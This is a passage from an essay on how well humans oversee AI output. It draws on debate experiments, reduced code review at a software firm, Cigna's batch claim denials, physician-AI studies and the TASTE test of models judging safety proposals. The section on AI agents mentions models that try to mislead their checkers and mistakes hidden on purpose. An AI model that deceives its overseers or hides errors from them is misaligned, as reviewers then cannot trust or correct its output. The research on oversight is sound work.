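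Debate raised participants' accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, while accuracy changed little with consultancy, from 51.3% to 48.8%. The improvement from debate is statistically significant, but 57.6% is not far above the 50% expected from guessing. The percentages imply that the debate group had about 92 people, so the true accuracy after debate could plausibly be from 47% to 67%. The group also started below 50%, perhaps partly by chance, so some of its improvement may be a return towards the average.

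Combining several people's judgements gave better results. When the researchers pooled participants' answers and gave more weight to confident ones, accuracy rose from 45.8% before the debate to 65.3% after it. Letting participants discuss the debate did not improve accuracy, which was 63.0% before the discussion and 62.2% afterwards. An MLR team could therefore record each reviewer's verdict before they meet to settle their differences.

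Weaker AI judges gave mixed results. Without instructions about what to believe beforehand, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.8% to 90.4% after reading the debates, while the small model Gemma-3-4B fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. A company that used a cheap model to judge the debates could make worse decisions than if it had held no debate.

Carro and colleagues explain that earlier experiments found a clearer benefit from debate when the debaters could read a document that the judge couldn't see. A reviewer with no time to open the trial paper is in nearly the same position as that judge, which is a reason to try debate in MLR review. But none of these experiments used drug promotion, and any benefit may shrink as models improve. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) cites a comparison of four oversight games in which oversight succeeded less often in every game as the supervised system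 grew stronger. It also cites evidence that larger models write text that is harder to criticise, although they also become better critics.

### Software: twice the output and less review

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) documented how a software company kept up with rising output by reviewing it less. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer told engineers to use AI to double their completed code changes within a year. The researchers followed 802 developers from January 2024 to April 2026.

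The company reached its target in the tenth month. Total changes rose to 3.1 times their early 2025 level, but the number of people reviewing them rose only 1.5 times, so each reviewer's load doubled. Review changed a great deal:

| Share of code changes | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| With any human review | 89% | 68% |
| With a written comment from a human reviewer | about 39% | about 21% |
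| With an automated AI review | about 19% | about 84% |

The share of changes that received no human review rose from 11% to 32% while the total number of changes tripled. If both increases are measured from the same starting point, about nine times as many changes went through unreviewed. The typical reviewer still commented on about three changes a month but approved roughly twice as many as before without comment. Among changes that received written comments, the slowest tenth took at least 73 hours in 2026, compared with about 63 before the rise in volume.

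Yet the share of changes that developers later reversed did not rise. Developers were also no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. This is evidence that a team can cut human review without a sudden drop in quality, and it weakens the case for having a person read everything. But these measures miss some defects, outages and code that becomes hard to maintain, as He and colleagues warn. They also studied only one company, which was unusually keen on AI.

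The result is less reassuring for MLR teams. Faulty code often fails a test or crashes, and the company can then restore the previous version. There is no such signal when an email is misleading, and withdrawing it doesn't undo the impression it left on a cardiologist who read it.

### Insurance: a signature in 1.2 seconds

In 2023, ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported on a process called PxDx at the American health insurer Cigna. Software checked the diagnosis on each claim against a list of those for which Cigna would pay for the procedure. If the diagnosis was not on the list, the software marked the claim for refusal, and company doctors signed the refusals in batches. According to internal records, the doctors refused over 300,000 claims in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, or about 100 hours in total.

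Cigna sent one patient, himself a doctor, a signed letter refusing to pay for a $350 vitamin D test on the grounds that it was not medically necessary. The test had found a deficiency. He appealed, and Cigna upheld its decision, partly because he had no earlier record of a deficiency. An outside reviewer overturned the decision seven months after the test. Cigna had estimated that only 5% of patients would appeal.

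Cigna told ProPublica that it was incorrect to say the process let doctors reject claims without examining them. Cigna Healthcare (2023) later said that PxDx was simple code-matching software, not AI. It said it used PxDx only after treatment, for about 50 low-cost tests and procedures, and paid most of these claims automatically. It also said that refusals through PxDx made up less than 1% of all its claims and that most patients paid nothing extra.

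Part of this reply is persuasive. Software is good at matching codes by fixed rules, and a doctor who rereads every match may add little. But then the company should say that software made the decision. By signing, the doctor told patients that a physician had judged their case, even though the codes could not show what was particular to each case.

A congressional committee and the Department of Labor opened inquiries, according to a later ProPublica report reposted by the doctors' campaign group PNHP. The report also describes Cigna dashboards that listed four minutes for deciding whether to authorise a treatment in advance. Day, a medical director there, recalled colleagues complaining that they couldn't do the job well in that time.

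Patients also sued, and in March 2025 a federal judge let part of their case proceed (*Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motion to Dismiss*, 2025). The health plans required a medical director to decide what was medically necessary. Courthouse News reports that the judge rejected Cigna's reading of that requirement, under which an algorithm could decide "so long as a medical director pushes the button". The ruling concerned only whether the patients had a case to argue. The two sides were still gathering evidence in August 2026, when they filed a *Joint Stipulation and Proposed Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026). Under their proposed timetable, arguments over whether the patients can sue as a group would continue until March 2027.

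Some American states have passed laws on AI in insurance decisions. Nebraska forbids insurers to use AI output as the sole basis for refusing care as medically unnecessary, according to the Kansas Legislative Research Department's *Artificial Intelligence Use in Health Insurance* (2026). Washington has a similar rule, according to RISE's *AI health insurance laws*. The word "sole" leaves the same gap as the PMCPA's "solely", because a doctor who signs fifty refusals in ten seconds has still taken part in the decision. Arizona goes further by requiring health professionals to review each case independently before a refusal. In Maryland, insurers must report refusals every quarter, and the state's insurance commissioner can investigate a significant rise. A regulator can act on such figures without proving how carefully each doctor read the cases.

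### Medicine: when a reviewer makes the result worse

So far, the danger has been that human review does nothing, but Ezekiel Emanuel and three co-authors argue that it can do harm. In *Will Autonomous AI Exceed AI-Aided Physicians as the Best Medical Care?*, published in the medical journal JAMA in August 2026, they predict that AI alone will soon do better than doctors, whether or not the doctors use AI, at five mental tasks, including diagnosis and prescribing.

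epocrates' *Will AI alone best physician-AI collaboration?* (2026) summarises a combined analysis of 106 experiments. Combining people and AI improved results when the people were better than the model, and made them worse when the model was better. In one comparison, GPT-4 alone had a median score of 92% for diagnostic reasoning, while physicians who used it scored 76%.

The evidence has several weaknesses. Nearly all of it comes from written cases and simulated tasks, which present symptoms more neatly than real patients do. One of the four authors is chief executive of an AI clinic company and another is an investor in it, so both have commercial interests in autonomous care. Consulting GPT-4 while working out a diagnosis is also a different task from reviewing a finished answer. John Whyte, the chief executive of the American Medical Association, rejected the conclusion and told Axios,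 in *Doctors argue their role in the age of AI* (2026), that "physicians have to be in the loop".

A simple calculation shows when a reviewer helps. Suppose an AI is right in a share *a* of cases. The reviewer corrects a share *c* of its wrong answers, but also replaces a share *w* of its right answers with wrong ones. Her review changes the overall accuracy by:

change = (1 − a) × c − a × w

If she spoils 2% of the right answers, she must correct at least this share of the wrong ones to avoid making the result worse:

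| AI accuracy | Wrong answers she must correct |
|---|---|
| 70% | 5% |
| 92% | 23% |
| 98% | 98% |
| 99% | impossible |

A reviewer can correct more of the AI's errors when her own errors overlap less with them. If they both misread the same unusual symptom, she will approve the wrong answer. If their errors are unrelated, she may help even if she is less accurate than the AI overall.

The person's best role depends on how accurate she is relative to the AI and how much their mistakes overlap. If she is clearly more accurate, she should decide and use the AI for advice. If the AI is more accurate but they make different mistakes, she can work out her own answer first and investigate only the disagreements. If the AI is more accurate and they make the same mistakes, reading each answer achieves little, and her time would be better spent following up what happened to patients and handling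 cases the AI was never tested on.

MLR review has an advantage here because the reviewer can veto the answer but doesn't normally replace it. If a pharmacist objects to a sound email, the company loses some time, but no cardiologist reads a false claim. So even a reviewer who is much less accurate than the software reduces the number of errors that get through whenever she catches one it missed. But she can make things worse if she dismisses correct flags or asks for a rewrite that introduces a mistake. A company could require a second person to agree before anyone dismisses a flag about something critical, such as a dose.

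### Whom the signature protects

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), technology policy scholar Ben Green examined 41 such policies. He argues that people mostly can't do what the policies expect of them, and that requiring oversight then makes matters worse because an agency can defend a faulty system by pointing to the person overseeing it. He proposes that agencies be required to show evidence that the oversight works before they adopt an algorithm.

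In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish examines what happens to that person when something goes wrong. The title refers to the part of a car that collapses in a crash to protect the driver. In a moral crumple zone, the nearest human operator absorbs the blame, which protects the technology's reputation. Elish discusses the nuclear accident at Three Mile Island and the crash of Air France Flight 447, in which public accounts focused on the operators' mistakes and paid less attention to the design of the systems they were trying to control.

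Both arguments apply to the signatory who receives 240 assets a week. Her certificate lets the company tell a regulator that a pharmacist examined every item. If an item misleads doctors, her name is on it, although she didn't decide how many emails to generate or how many signatories to hire.

Defenders of sign-off can reply that a company has more reason to invest in checking when a named person has to sign. The signatory's registration is at stake, so she has a strong motive to refuse items she hasn't had time to read, and in Britain each refusal delays a campaign. At some point it becomes cheaper for the company to hire a second signatory, buy better software or generate fewer versions than to accept the delays.

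The Cigna case partly supports each side. The patients could not have argued that the company broke its promise if their plans hadn't required a doctor's decision. They also sued the company rather than the doctors, which is the opposite of what Elish's argument would predict. But for more than a decade before reporters obtained the internal records, the doctors' signatures made Cigna's refusals look like medical judgements. Cigna also recorded how many cases each doctor handled and sent the doctors monthly scorecards, so it could have seen that they weren't reading the files.

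The reply therefore works only if the signatory can refuse without damaging her career and the company cannot pass the item to someone more lenient. Someone outside the marketing team must also see how many items she signs and how many planted errors she finds. Without that, Green is right that the signature mainly protects the system. If a regulator punishes the signatory but the company pays nothing, the company also has little reason to give her more time.

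### What carries over from medicines promotion

When two reviewers disagree about whether a claim about a drug goes too far, they can often settle it by reading the drug's approved label and the trial paper. Planting errors and sampling for flaws also depend on such references, because someone has to know what counts as an error.

An outside regulator adds a check that the company doesn't control, and its decisions show reviewers where their own standards are too loose.

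Other fields with a written standard could borrow the methods fairly directly. An accountant who signs AI-prepared tax returns can compare them with the tax code, and her firm can plant errors, record what she opens and limit how many returns she signs in a day. The insurance example shows that having a written standard doesn't ensure such checks, since Cigna had written coverage policies too.

Much AI output can't be checked against a reference like the label. If a manager asks a model which of two markets to enter, no document contains the right answer. Even in medicines promotion, a reviewer can't tell from the label whether the stroke email leaves a cardiologist too optimistic. Judging that net impression is closer to what people do when they oversee AI elsewhere.

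AI agents create two further difficulties. An agent that works on a task for several hours may take thousands of steps, so there is no final form to certify before it acts. A model may also try to mislead the person checking it, and scalable oversight researchers want their methods to work even then. An MLR team can plant ordinary mistakes, such as a wrong dose, to measure how well its reviewers catch them, but deliberately hidden mistakes could be much harder to find.

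### Judging research without an approved label

AI safety research shows how hard oversight becomes without a reference to check against. If AI systems are to do more of this research, someone has to decide which of their proposals deserve time and money. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) tested whether models can make that choice. They had Claude Opus 4.6 write 135 research proposals and asked ten safety researchers to score them. In the final test, models had to pick which of two proposals an experienced researcher had preferred.

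The best model in the August 2026 test, Fable 5, matched the researchers' labels on 60% of the 92 pairs, compared with an estimated 77% for human researchers. With so few pairs, each model's result could be off by about ten percentage points, and most models did no better than chance. Some models' preferences also shifted by up to 25 percentage points when the same two proposals appeared in the opposite order.

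The 77% agreement rate among researchers is less reassuring than it looks, because the test leaves out most of the close decisions, where an overseer most needs help. At first, researchers agreed with one another's preferences only 53% of the time, about the rate expected by chance. Baig and colleagues then had them discuss the proposals in pairs and kept only the judgements about which a researcher felt strongly confident, and agreement rose to 68%. It reached 77% when they also required a difference of at least two points on a five-point scale.

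If all ten researchers share a mistaken idea about which methods will work, a model that matches their judgments perfectly will repeat the mistake. In medicines promotion, a trial result can eventually prove a reviewer wrong, but a research proposal gets that kind of test only if someone carries it out. Even then, nobody learns what a rejected alternative would have achieved.

More time might improve the judgements of both people and models. The researchers spent about six minutes reading each proposal and four discussing it, and the signatory with 240 assets has the same ten minutes for each asset. A commenter on *TASTE* objected that neither the researchers nor the models had enough resources to form a considered opinion. Fable 5's results are consistent with this, since it scored 48% when it used little reasoning and 60% when it used the most.

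Discussion alone did not make the researchers agree more. Agreement across all their judgements was 53% before discussion and 49% afterwards, and it reached 68% only among confident judgements. Confidence was also informative in the debate experiment, where participants who rated their confidence at least 85 out of 100 were right 75% of the time, compared with 61% for everyone, but they made up only 28% of the group. An overseer who has nothing to check an answer against can at least record how sure she is and pass doubtful cases to someone with more time.
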